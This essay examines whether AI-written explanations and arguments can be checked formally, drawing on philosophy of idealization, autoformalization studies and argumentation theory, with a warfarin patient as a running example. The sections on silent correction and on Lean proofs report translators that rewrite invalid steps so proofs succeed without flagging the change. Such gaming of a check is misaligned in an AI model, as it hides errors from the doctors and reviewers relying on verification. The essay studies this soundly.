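A clinic could make these decisions in advance by stipulating that "epistaxis" means "nosebleed", that "a little high" means "slightly high", and so on for a few hundred terms. Quine found this kind of synonymy clear. If summaries used only those terms, in sentences with fixed translations into a decidable language, a program could compare them exactly. It couldn't do so if a chatbot reworded the ibuprofen warning as "best steer clear of Advil for now".

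## When is a simplified explanation acceptable even though it is false?

Suppose Ms A asks a chatbot what an INR is, and it replies that INR measures "how thin your blood is". This is literally false, because INR measures how slowly blood clots, not how runny it is. The laboratory adds a clotting agent to a sample and times the clot, so an INR of 3.8 means roughly that Ms A's sample took 3.8 times as long as normal. The simplified explanation is still often useful, because if Ms A hears that her blood is too thin, she will correctly expect to bleed more easily.

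A checker that accepted only true sentences would reject this explanation and much of any physics textbook. To recognize acceptable simplifications, it would need a standard other than truth.

### Abstraction, approximation and idealization

*Idealization and abstraction* describes abstraction as leaving out detail, and idealization as a deliberate mismatch between a description and the world. "Your INR was above its target range" is an abstraction because it omits the number but is still true. "Your INR was about 4" is an approximation, or an inexact description. "Your warfarin dose sets your INR" is an idealization if the nurse who says it knows that diet, illness and other medicines also affect INR, and ignores them to keep the explanation simple.

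In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) uses "idealization" more narrowly, to mean a second system that stands in for the system being studied. When a ball falls through air that resists it slightly, its speed after t seconds is at first very nearly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula gt is an approximation of the ball's speed, while an imaginary ball in a vacuum, which obeys the formula exactly, is an idealization. A stand-in may suit one question but not another. In Norton's example, a clay brick can represent a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not how they float.

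Abstraction can make a claim broader by leaving out words, even though it sounds like the safest of the three. For example, a trial might find that a gel reduced knee pain over six weeks in adults under 65. "The gel relieves knee pain" omits the age limit and the duration, and it doesn't follow from the trial's result. Ms A, who is 71, would need to know the age limit to see that the finding may not apply to her.

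A checker also has to distinguish idealization from error, and the text alone may not show which it is. A haematologist simplifying for a patient and a confused student could both write "how thin your blood is". It is even harder to tell whether an LLM wrote it deliberately. The checker can only judge whether a well-informed author would have had a good reason to keep the falsehood.

### A pendulum with a tolerance

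For some falsehoods, people can say exactly when they are acceptable. Physics textbooks give the time a pendulum of length L takes to swing out and back as:

*T₀ = 2π√(L/g).*

The derivation replaces the sine of the pendulum's angle with the angle itself, which is nearly right for small angles. Without that step, the period of a frictionless pendulum released at an angle θ, in radians, is:

*T = T₀(1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).*

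At 20 degrees, θ is about 0.349 and the bracket comes to 1.0077. The gap grows quickly at wider angles:

| Release angle from vertical | How much longer T is than T₀ |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% |
| 20° | 0.8% |
| 45° | 4% |
| 90° | 18% |

To turn this into a formal specification, someone has to fix a quantity, a range and a tolerance. Here the quantity could be the period, the range all release angles up to 20 degrees, and the tolerance 1%:

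*for every θ from 0° to 20°, |T₀ − T| ≤ 0.01 × T.*

The textbook formula meets this condition. Because the error grows with the angle, checking 20 degrees covers every smaller swing too.

How much error is acceptable depends on the explanation's use, not on the mathematics. An error of 0.8% hardly matters to a class timing a pendulum with a stopwatch, but a clock designed with the formula and swinging 20 degrees each way would lose about 11 minutes a day. Norton notes that a 10% error can be a good approximation in one context and an egregious one in another, and he doubts that a single standard covers every case.

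A tolerance can also allow an INR of 3.8 to be rounded to "about 4". But explaining INR as "how thin your blood is" replaces clotting time with runniness, which is a different quantity, so the error can't be expressed as a percentage and a tolerance doesn't apply.

### Falsehoods about what makes no difference

Philosophers of science have tried to explain why such falsehoods are acceptable when nobody can put a number on the error. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, and finds little agreement about what justifies it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that this is because the word covers three practices, each with its own justification:

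- Galilean idealization makes a problem manageable, and scientists can remove the distortion as their methods improve.
- Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most.
- Multiple-models idealization uses several models that may conflict, each suited to a different aim.

A nurse who gives Ms A a simplified explanation could defend it by promising a fuller account later, by saying that she has kept what matters, or by pointing out that the laboratory uses a different explanation for a different purpose. Anyone writing a specification would have to state which defence is acceptable, because each requires a different check.

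Michael Strevens (2011) developed an influential version of the minimalist defence in *Depth*. He holds that understanding means knowing correct scientific explanations, which makes it puzzling that false assumptions help. His answer is that they show which factors are irrelevant. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a standard derivation assumes that the gas particles don't interact. The particles do interact, but in a thin, hot gas the interactions make no difference to the law, and setting them to zero conveys this vividly.

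Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains how Strevens would interpret false simplifications. Suppose an economist explains why four neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price by assuming that drivers can find out prices at no cost. On a charitable reading, the economist means only that the cost lies in a range that includes zero. The width of the range depends on what needs explaining. It is fairly wide if the question is why the prices match, but narrow if it is why the stations put up such big price signs, since the signs exist to reduce that cost.

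"Your warfarin dose sets your INR" fits this account well. It can leave out Ms A's diet when explaining why she should skip a dose, because skipping a dose will tend to lower her INR whatever she eats. "How thin your blood is" fits badly because it misdescribes clotting, the factor that explains why her nosebleeds may last longer, rather than setting an irrelevant factor to zero. Strevens could read "thin" loosely as "slow to clot", but the description would then be true and wouldn't need his account to justify it.

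A specification along these lines would list the causes that make a difference to the fact being explained, and allow falsehoods only about the rest. Strevens finds those causes by starting with true premises from which the event follows by causal steps, then weakening them as far as possible without breaking the derivation. If Sam is sick after eating a carton of raw eggs, this method removes the time Sam bought them, because the derivation works without it. Weakening alone would also allow the premise "Sam ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka". Strevens rules this out by requiring the remaining causal routes to form one continuous range, which they don't here because there is nothing between the eggs and the vodka.

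Weatherson doubts that this works in the social sciences. Economists explain oil companies' profits in drilling auctions by assuming that the companies follow equilibrium strategies from game theory. The companies might do so because they are rational, because they fear that rivals will learn their plans, or because companies with other strategies have gone out of business. These causes are quite separate, yet the explanation seems good. So there is no agreed rule even for deciding which causes are relevant.

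### True enough for what?

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Catherine Elgin (2022) agrees with Strevens that the details a model ignores are often irrelevant, but she goes further and argues that scientists ought to ignore them, because too much information hides patterns. She calls a falsehood felicitous if its inaccuracy gives people non-accidental access to something real that they would otherwise miss.

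One of Elgin's examples, taken from Angela Potochnik, is water dripping from a tap. A model of the moment when a drop breaks off treats the water as a vertical line and neglects gravity. Nobody can solve the full equations, but Elgin argues that even a full solution would not show that gravity is irrelevant at that moment, or why different liquids take the same shape as they break.

The word "thin" helps Ms A grasp a real pattern, that people with a higher INR bleed more easily. But it may also suggest that drinking less water would thicken her blood and lower her INR, which is false. A specification based on Elgin's view would therefore have to name the pattern the reader should grasp, and someone would have to check that the false explanation conveys it without suggesting patterns that don't exist.

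In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik credits Elgin with the insight that whether a statement is acceptable depends on its role. It is fine to assume that gas particles don't interact when doing a calculation, but not to assert this as a central claim about gases. Potochnik adds that the purpose of the whole representation also matters, so a statement is acceptable if its divergence from the truth is insignificant given both its role and that purpose.

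Potochnik's example is the assumption in biology that a population is infinitely large. This removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes spread. A biologist can use the assumption to study natural selection even if drift had some influence on the result, but it is useless for studying drift. Potochnik disagrees with Strevens because she allows falsehoods about causes that did make a difference, as long as those causes are incidental to the question and didn't overwhelm the cause under study.

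Similarly, "Your warfarin dose sets your INR" is acceptable when Ms A asks why she should skip a dose. But it misleads her if she asks why her INR rose although her dose hadn't changed, because the cause is probably her diet, an illness or a new medicine. The sentence and the medical facts are the same in both cases, so a checker given only those couldn't judge both correctly.

"How thin your blood is" has trouble meeting the role condition. Biologists who model a population as infinite know that no population is, and Potochnik thinks acknowledged falsehoods can depart dramatically from the truth without harm. But Ms A asked what INR measures, and nothing warns her that the reply isn't literally true, so she would take it as fact. The chatbot could fix this by adding "doctors say 'thin', but they mean slow to clot".

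### Do the nearby truths do all the work?

In *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019), Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that philosophers have given falsehoods too much credit. In their view, falsehoods are merely convenient. They make calculations easier and important features more noticeable, but anything they contribute to understanding comes from closely related truths.

They support this with a more accurate equation for gases, which does allow for interactions between particles:

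*PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …*

B accounts for interactions between pairs of particles, C for interactions among triplets, and so on. When the gas is spread thinly, V is large and these terms almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. The longer derivation therefore shows that interactions are irrelevant in this case without assuming that there are none. If the terms hadn't vanished, the idealization would have misled us, so it is reliable only because it closely matches the more accurate account.

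Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a falsehood isn't necessarily valuable just because people wouldn't have learned the truth without it. In their deliberately silly example, some people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to count it as a contribution to science.

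On their view, the case for describing INR as "how thin your blood is" is weak. Saying that INR measures how slowly blood clots is closer to the truth and about as short and easy to understand. This is also a simplification, because the test covers only part of the clotting process, but it names the right quantity. The remaining argument for "thin" is that Ms A already knows warfarin as a "blood thinner".

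Sullivan and Khalifa also distinguish understanding what an explanation says, which they call legibility, from understanding the thing it explains, and they note that many crackpot theories are legible. Grading AI-written explanations by asking readers whether they were clear can therefore miss whether those readers understood the subject. Ms A, for example, could find "thin" clear and still not know what her test measured.

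Potochnik replies in *Abandoning Veritism* that convenience can't explain why idealizations are everywhere in science, because scientists make no general effort to remove them, even when they have something more accurate. She thinks scientists keep them because accuracy can hide the pattern that people want to see. Game theory, for example, explains cooperation between bacteria and between governments by assuming that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success. Replacing this assumption with the actual genetics of one species would make the explanation more accurate, but it would no longer apply to governments.

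The two sides disagree more about why a simplified explanation is acceptable than about which ones are. Potochnik grants that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy, and Sullivan and Khalifa grant that scientists may sometimes be able to understand only the idealized version. Sullivan and Khalifa's view is more practical for writing a specification, because it requires the author to supply a nearby truth that others can examine. On Potochnik's view, the author must state the pattern, the audience's interests and the purpose, which is more work and harder to check.

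### Taking the falsehood out

The gas example suggests that a false assumption is harmless if replacing it with an accurate one barely changes the conclusion.

Scientists can test a simplifying assumption by making it more realistic, if they can change it on its own. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* objects that many models distort so much at once that nobody can separate the harmless parts from the rest. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) think philosophers have set the standard for such tests too high. They use cases from physics to argue that scientists can justify an idealization without reversing it completely.

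*SIDEs* (2024) applies ideas about idealization to two common types of simplified explanation of AI models' decisions: feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their influence on a decision, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. These methods often fail the minimalist standard of keeping the factors that matter, though the analysis is qualitative and doesn't give a failure rate. *SIDEs* also argues that measuring how closely an explanation matches the model isn't enough, because people need to know the explanation's limits and when to use it.

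### A tolerance for misunderstandings

A clinic could adapt the replacement test to Ms A's explanation. Nobody can measure how far "thin" is from the truth, but the clinic can measure what patients believe after reading it. It might give one group of patients the sentence about thin blood and another group the sentence about slow clotting, and then ask:

1. Does a higher INR mean that you bleed more easily or less easily?
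2. Should you tell the clinic about nosebleeds?
3. Would drinking less water bring your INR down?

The clinic could accept a wording if at least 95% of patients answered each question correctly. Like the pendulum specification, this test has a quantity (the share of correct answers), a range (the patients and the questions) and a tolerance (5%). If both wordings did equally well on the first two questions but "thin" did worse on the third, the clinic would have a reason to prefer "how slowly your blood clots".

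The result would be much weaker than the one for the pendulum. Checking a swing of 20 degrees covers every smaller swing, but no patient's correct answers guarantee that other patients will answer correctly. A trial with 200 patients gives an estimate for similar patients, and Ms A may be one of the 5%. The clinic would also need a new trial for each new wording, and a chatbot may word its explanation of INR differently every time someone asks.

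Someone also has to choose the trial's questions. If no one at the clinic guesses that a patient with "thin" blood might take iron tablets to thicken it, the questions won't cover iron, and the wording could pass the trial.

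## Can an argument be checked by translating it into logic?

Advice can contain only true sentences and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Suppose an LLM writes to Ms A's doctor: "Her INR is above range and she is bleeding, so she should skip a dose." Theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but only if both are written in a formal language. Translating ordinary language into a formal one is called formalization, or autoformalization when a computer does it.

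### From a sentence to a proof

For the LLM's argument, the procedure is:

1. Choose predicates. Let a stand for Ms A, H(x) for "x's INR is above x's target range", B(x) for "x is bleeding" and S(x) for "x should skip a dose".
2. Translate the argument. The premises become H(a) and B(a), and the conclusion becomes S(a).
3. Run a prover. It finds no proof, because nothing in the formulas connects INR or bleeding with doses. In a model where H and B are true of Ms A and S is false, the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.
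4. Add the unstated premise: *for every x, if H(x) and B(x), then S(x).*
5. Run the prover again. Applied to Ms A, the new premise gives "if H(a) and B(a), then S(a)", and S(a) follows by modus ponens.

A trusted checker can test the resulting certificate, but the argument's validity shows little, because any argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". Here that premise would be "if Ms A's INR is above range and she is bleeding, she should skip a dose", which only restates the argument.

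The general premise in step 4 is more useful because a doctor can test it on other patients. For example, a man with an INR of 3.1 who has just cut himself shaving is above range and bleeding, but many doctors would leave his dose alone. Two doctors who agree about Ms A's INR and her nosebleeds can still disagree about her dose, because they disagree about a premise that the LLM never wrote down.

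Someone could narrow the premise to patients who are at least 0.5 above range, have bled without an obvious cause, and don't have a mechanical heart valve. The narrower premise is more plausible, but the proof now needs three facts about Ms A, and her note doesn't mention her heart valves. The prover will reject the argument until someone adds that she doesn't have a mechanical valve. There may always be another exception, so some researchers prefer methods that allow later objections to defeat an argument.

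### What a successful proof leaves open

A proof answers only one of the questions that Ms A's doctor needs to ask:

| Question | How the answer could be no | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | The general premise is missing | A prover |
| Is the translation right? | B means "bleeding now" in one premise and "has bled this month" in another | Someone who understands both the English and the formulas |
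| Are the premises true? | Some patients with a high INR and bleeding should take their usual dose | Medical evidence and judgment |

The translation error in the table would be easy to make. Ms A's note records two nosebleeds this month, which a translator might write as B(a). If the clinic's rule is about people who are bleeding now, the English argument has a gap. The prover still accepts the translated argument, because B stands for both the recent nosebleeds and the current bleeding.

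### What makes a translation right?

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, review 81 papers and propose a general definition of formalization. It turns an expression in an informal language into a well-formed expression in a formal one that is equivalent in meaning according to some criterion E. They leave E undefined and let each application choose which aspects of meaning to preserve. Since E concerns the meaning of ordinary language, a program usually can't apply it directly, so they add a second, computable criterion, V, that approximates E.

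Philosophers of logic have tried to say more about E. In "Criteria for Logical Formalization" (2013), Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda judge a formula by the arguments it appears in. They call a formula reliable if the valid arguments it appears in are also good arguments in ordinary language. They call it ambitious if it captures many of the good arguments that use the original sentence.

The sentence "Ms A has had two nosebleeds" can be translated into logic in several ways. A single predicate, T(a), is reliable but not ambitious, because we can't derive "Ms A has had a nosebleed" from it. We can derive that from a formula stating that there are two different nosebleeds, both Ms A's. A formula stating that there are exactly two also lets us derive "Ms A hasn't had three nosebleeds". The original sentence suggests this but doesn't strictly entail it, so this formula is less reliable.

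These criteria depend on knowing which ordinary arguments are good, which the translation was supposed to help us find out. Peregrin and Svoboda, like Georg Brun in "Reconstructing Arguments" (2014), answer that people adjust their formulas and their judgments to each other until they fit, a process called reflective equilibrium. This is a reasonable account of how a logician works, but it doesn't give a program a test to run. The people who label entailments also often disagree about which inferences are good.

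Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, turn a similar idea into an automatic test for mathematics. They imagine all the formalizations of a statement that competent mathematicians would accept, with a probability for each. If I is one of these drawn at random, a formula F is ε-faithful when:

*Pr(F and I are provably equivalent) ≥ 1 − ε.*

Nobody can list all the acceptable formalizations, so the program tests a formalization by its consequences. An LLM writes some statements that should follow from the original theorem and others that shouldn't, and a prover checks which ones follow from the formalization. On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, this method caught 89.6% of the wrong formalizations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct ones, while an LLM judge caught 63.3% of the wrong ones. But the method relies on an LLM to choose the test statements and on software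 to translate them correctly into Lean. It also needs a large library of formal background knowledge. Mathematicians have one for Lean, but no comparable library exists for deciding what follows from "she is bleeding".

### Letting the prover ask for more premises

An LLM can use a failed proof to find what its explanation is missing. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this with the proof assistant Isabelle. An LLM translates into logic a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows from the premise. If the provers fail, the LLM receives the step that failed and revises the explanation, up to ten times.

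In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation adds only that a man and a woman are at the park. The proof fails at "people outside" because it has no premise that men and women are people, or that parks are outside. Human readers supply both facts without noticing.

The researchers tested 100 items from each of three datasets. With the model DeepSeek-V3, these shares of the explanations were provable:

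| Dataset | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 41% | 95% |
| QASC (science questions) | 17% | 90% |
| WorldTree (longer science explanations) | 7% | 73% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't mean that 73% of the original WorldTree explanations were sound. The LLM changed them until a proof succeeded, as we did with Ms A's argument, and a prover doesn't check whether the added premises are true. It would accept "all animals are mammals" if that completed the proof. The system tests for contradictory premises, from which anything can be proved, by trying to prove a plain falsehood. A false premise that contradicts nothing else passes this test.

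To catch such premises, an LLM compares words like "all" and "some" in the formulas with common knowledge in another step. When Quan and colleagues removed this step for DeepSeek-V3 on QASC, the share of provable explanations rose from 90% to 93%. However, in a manual check of sampled translations, the rate of errors with such words was 10 points higher, at 35%. The share of explanations that can be proved can therefore rise even when the translations get worse.

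### Translating a policy in advance

An organization can settle some of its disputed premises by writing them down as policy. If Ms A's clinic has a rule about who should skip a dose, a checker only has to decide whether the LLM's advice follows from that rule and her record. Anyone who disputes the rule can raise it with the clinic, so the checker doesn't have to reconsider it for each summary.

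*VERAFI* (2025) describes a system built by Amazon researchers in which an LLM turns a policy document into formal rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for automatic solvers, and keeps ordinary-language versions alongside them. Amazon sells this approach as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its AI service Bedrock. The guarantee holds only if the software translates both the policy and each answer correctly. If the LLM mistranslates a policy, the system will apply an exact check against the wrong rule to every later answer.

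*interwhen* (2026) reports a similar method that turns policies into small verifying programs. It aims for the translation to be sound, meaning that a verifier's output matches its rule on all inputs, and complete, meaning that each rule is covered by at least one verifier. The method suits a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original payment source. It doesn't suit rules like "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as well, because soundness is undefined for them until someone decides how soon is soon enough, or which customers' wishes count.

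### There and back again

Organizations with hundreds of rules would like to know which translations to distrust without having an expert read them all. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose translating each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. Suppose an invented clinic rule is "Patients whose INR is above range should skip a dose, unless they have a mechanical heart valve", and V(x) means that x has such a valve. The algorithm is:

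1. Formalize. An LLM writes *for every x, if H(x) and not V(x), then S(x).*
2. Translate back. A separate call to the LLM, which sees the formula but not the rule, writes "A patient whose INR is above range and who has no mechanical heart valve should skip a dose."
3. Formalize again. Another call, which sees only the new sentence, writes a second formula.
4. Compare. A solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.
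5. Repair. Otherwise, an LLM identifies the first step that changed the meaning and redoes it and the steps after it. The program tries this up to three times.

Exceptions are a common source of trouble. Step 2 might produce "Patients with a mechanical heart valve should not skip a dose", which leaves out everyone without a valve. The second formula would then differ from the first, and the solver would detect the difference. But if step 1 drops the "unless" clause, step 2 has no exception to describe and step 3 has none to translate. The two formulas then match even though both are wrong, so a match is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof of one. Amrollahi and colleagues give this warning themselves.

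A test of the method used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate 227 Texas statutory rules into logic, 150 about traffic and 77 about wildlife. Before repair, 45% to 67% of rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. When each model diagnosed and repaired its own translations, 79% to 86% passed.

To test whether rules that passed kept their meaning better than rules that failed, the researchers used an NLI model to compare each original rule with its translation back into English. They counted a rule as having drifted if the NLI model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. After repair, 9% to 24% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 14% to 45% of those that failed. For each combination of model and subject, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that failed as among those that passed.

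The NLI model makes mistakes, so one of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failure often doesn't come from an error in the first formula, since either of the later translations can cause a mismatch. The check is therefore more useful for deciding which rules an expert should read first than for accepting or rejecting them.

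The LLMs also did not do the whole translation. Before the experiment began, people and an LLM had done much of step 1 in Ms A's example by preparing a list of nearly 200 predicates for the traffic and wildlife rules. The program translated each rule separately, although laws often depend on definitions in other sections.

### Reading the formula without knowing the request

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, stop after the translation back into English and have an LLM judge compare it with the original request. They hide the request from the translator because a model that has read "remove the front element" may describe the formula that way even if it means something else. In one example, the formal contract for that request specifies removing the last element instead. The translator, which saw only the contract, wrote that the result contained "all elements except the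 last one", and the judge detected the difference.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so a judge can't get a high score just by noticing that a formula was edited. In the part about programs, all 182 defective pairs still pass formal verification.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the method had a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93%, which was 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the same model scored when asked directly whether the request and the formula agreed. Some of that gain came from a list of harmless rewrites in the judge's instructions. When the direct question also included the list, the gain fell to 4.2 to 6.0 points.

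Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct formulas. On the Lean statements, Amster and colleagues found that the method caught 88.4% of wrong formulas, compared with 95.9% for the better-informed direct question. A clinic might not want to miss more wrong formulas in exchange for rejecting fewer correct ones. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing from a version of the method that let it see the formula, because it already scored 92% to 96% when it had the list. The separate translation may therefore matter less as judges improve.

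### When the context is missing

Checking whether a formula matches a sentence sometimes requires the surrounding text. For example, if "she is bleeding" is translated into a predicate for "has bled this month", a checker needs to read the note the sentence came from to know whether the translation is right.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) tests whether models notice this in mathematics. In one example, the theorem comes from a textbook in which V is a vector space over either the real or the complex numbers. The formalization in an expert-curated benchmark covered only the complex numbers, and a later group of experts judged it unfaithful. The error is hard to see in the theorem alone, because the book defines its notation elsewhere.

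The researchers' main benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 items with the necessary context. Experts marked which phrase in the English corresponds to which part of the formula, and whether each match is faithful. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models at finding defects, judged whether a whole formalization was faithful with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, so someone who corrected only the defects it reported would often leave others in place.

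A companion set withholds the context, leaving 85 items that could be faithful or unfaithful depending on the reading. Astra labeled only 28.2% of these as unsettled and gave a definite verdict on the rest. Yet when Feng and colleagues supplied context that fixed one reading or the other, Astra classified both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For a clinic, this suggests giving the checker the whole note and the clinic's definitions rather than relying on it to flag missing context.

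### Translations that repair the argument

An LLM can also correct errors in an argument while translating it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, had an LLM alter each one to make it invalid, and checked whether the translation of the altered step was provable. If it was, the translator had probably removed the error.

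One altered step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and its conclusion contained 51 instead of 45. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false conclusion followed from it. In the correct version of the step, Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number.

All four specialized translators often made such corrections, probably partly because their training rewarded provable output. The ones that were better at translating correct steps made them more often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them less often. The problem matters most for checking arguments, because a checker is supposed to find the bad steps. If an LLM changed "has bled this month" to "is bleeding now" to make Ms A's argument work, and didn't flag the change, the doctor would see a successful proof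 and never learn about the gap.

### Does a Lean proof vouch for the prose beside it?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that even when a paper's Lean code states the right theorem, the Lean proof may not be the one in the paper.

Their simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the factorization p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0, p is 1 but the product is −1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, although the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate is invalid.

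Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. In another place, both the bound and the method of proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's lemmas are false. They argue only that the code doesn't verify the written proof.

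How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know whether solutions can blow up has an answer, but someone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work has to check it by hand. Explanations in a clinic are more like the second case. If the LLM gives a wrong reason for correct advice to skip a dose, Ms A comes to no harm, but a doctor who remembers the reason may apply it to the next patient.

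An LLM could write a new explanation from the formal proof, but somebody would still have to check that the explanation matched the proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a program could still resolve many of them.

### Is a formula that people can read already a gain?

One could reply that a formalization doesn't need to be certified to be useful. An explicit argument is easier to read and object to than a vague paragraph.

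A study of access policies, which control who may use which files and services in a cloud system, gives this some support. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes in readable terms exactly which requests a policy allows. An LLM simplifies the description, and the tool discards the simplified version if it departs too far from the policy. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of checking a policy change.

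But access policies are already formal, so the program can measure how well a description fits. No program can do this for Ms A's note. Formal text also becomes harder to check by reading as it grows. A mathematician can compare one theorem with its formula, but Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check a large body of law by hand. Experts missed the problem in the vector space example even though they had only one statement to read.

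The reply holds for Ms A's argument because the argument is short. A busy doctor might accept "Her INR is above range and she is bleeding, so she should skip a dose". The same doctor is more likely to question "Every patient whose INR is above range and who is bleeding should skip a dose", and to think of the man who cut himself shaving. The clinic could therefore show doctors the added premise in plain English and tell them that the advice depends on it, instead of labelling the argument as logically checked.

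## Can a checker decide which arguments survive their objections?

Most of the reasons people give in advice and essays are defeasible, meaning that even a good reason can lose its force when more information arrives. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) gives an example in which we believe that John was in a London park one morning because we saw him there. Then Jan tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, so we begin to doubt what we saw. Later we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore had a reason to lie, so we return to our original belief.

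Advice about Ms A's warfarin can go back and forth in the same way. Here are three arguments that an LLM might give her doctor:

- **A:** Her INR is above range and she has had nosebleeds, so she should skip a dose.
- **B:** Skipping a dose raises her risk of a stroke, so she should not skip one.
- **C:** At an INR of 3.8, one skipped dose leaves her with enough protection, so B is no reason to take it.

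A theorem prover can't weigh A and B against each other. If someone translates both into classical logic and accepts all their premises, the result is just a contradiction.

### Arguments and attacks

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) records only which arguments attack which, and ignores what they contain. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a set of attacks, where each attack is an ordered pair with the attacker first. For Ms A, the arguments are {A, B, C} and the attacks are {(B, A), (C, B)}, because B attacks A and C attacks B.

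The other definitions concern a set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, something in S attacks that argument.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is the grounded extension if it is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

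To compute the grounded extension, write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends, start with the empty set, and apply F until nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The only argument that attacks A is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so the computation stops.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, so the advice to skip a dose stands.

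Dung summarizes the idea with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Suppose the doctor then learns that Ms A has a mechanical heart valve and needs more protection than C assumes. This new argument, D, attacks C. Now F(∅) = {D} and F({D}) = {B, D}, where the computation stops. The checker rejects A, although A, B and C have not changed.

### When two arguments attack each other

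If we remove C and D and let A and B attack each other, each argument has an attacker. The empty set attacks nothing, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he wasn't.

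A checker can accept an argument if it is in at least one preferred extension (credulous acceptance) or only if it is in all of them (skeptical acceptance). Here the credulous rule accepts both A and B, and the skeptical rule accepts neither. A clinic would presumably want the skeptical rule for a warfarin dose, while the credulous rule might be enough for a teacher who asks only whether an essay's position is defensible. Dung grants that nobody can formally prove his theory correct and supports it with examples and applications, so whoever writes the specification has to choose the rule.

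### Which questions can a computer answer quickly?

The grounded extension is easy to compute, because every round either adds an argument or ends the computation. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, survey how hard such questions are in general:

| Question | Difficulty | Certificate that X passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is X in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time | None needed, since the checker can recompute the answer |
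| Is X in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete | An admissible set that contains X |
| Is X in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still | No short one known for the general case |

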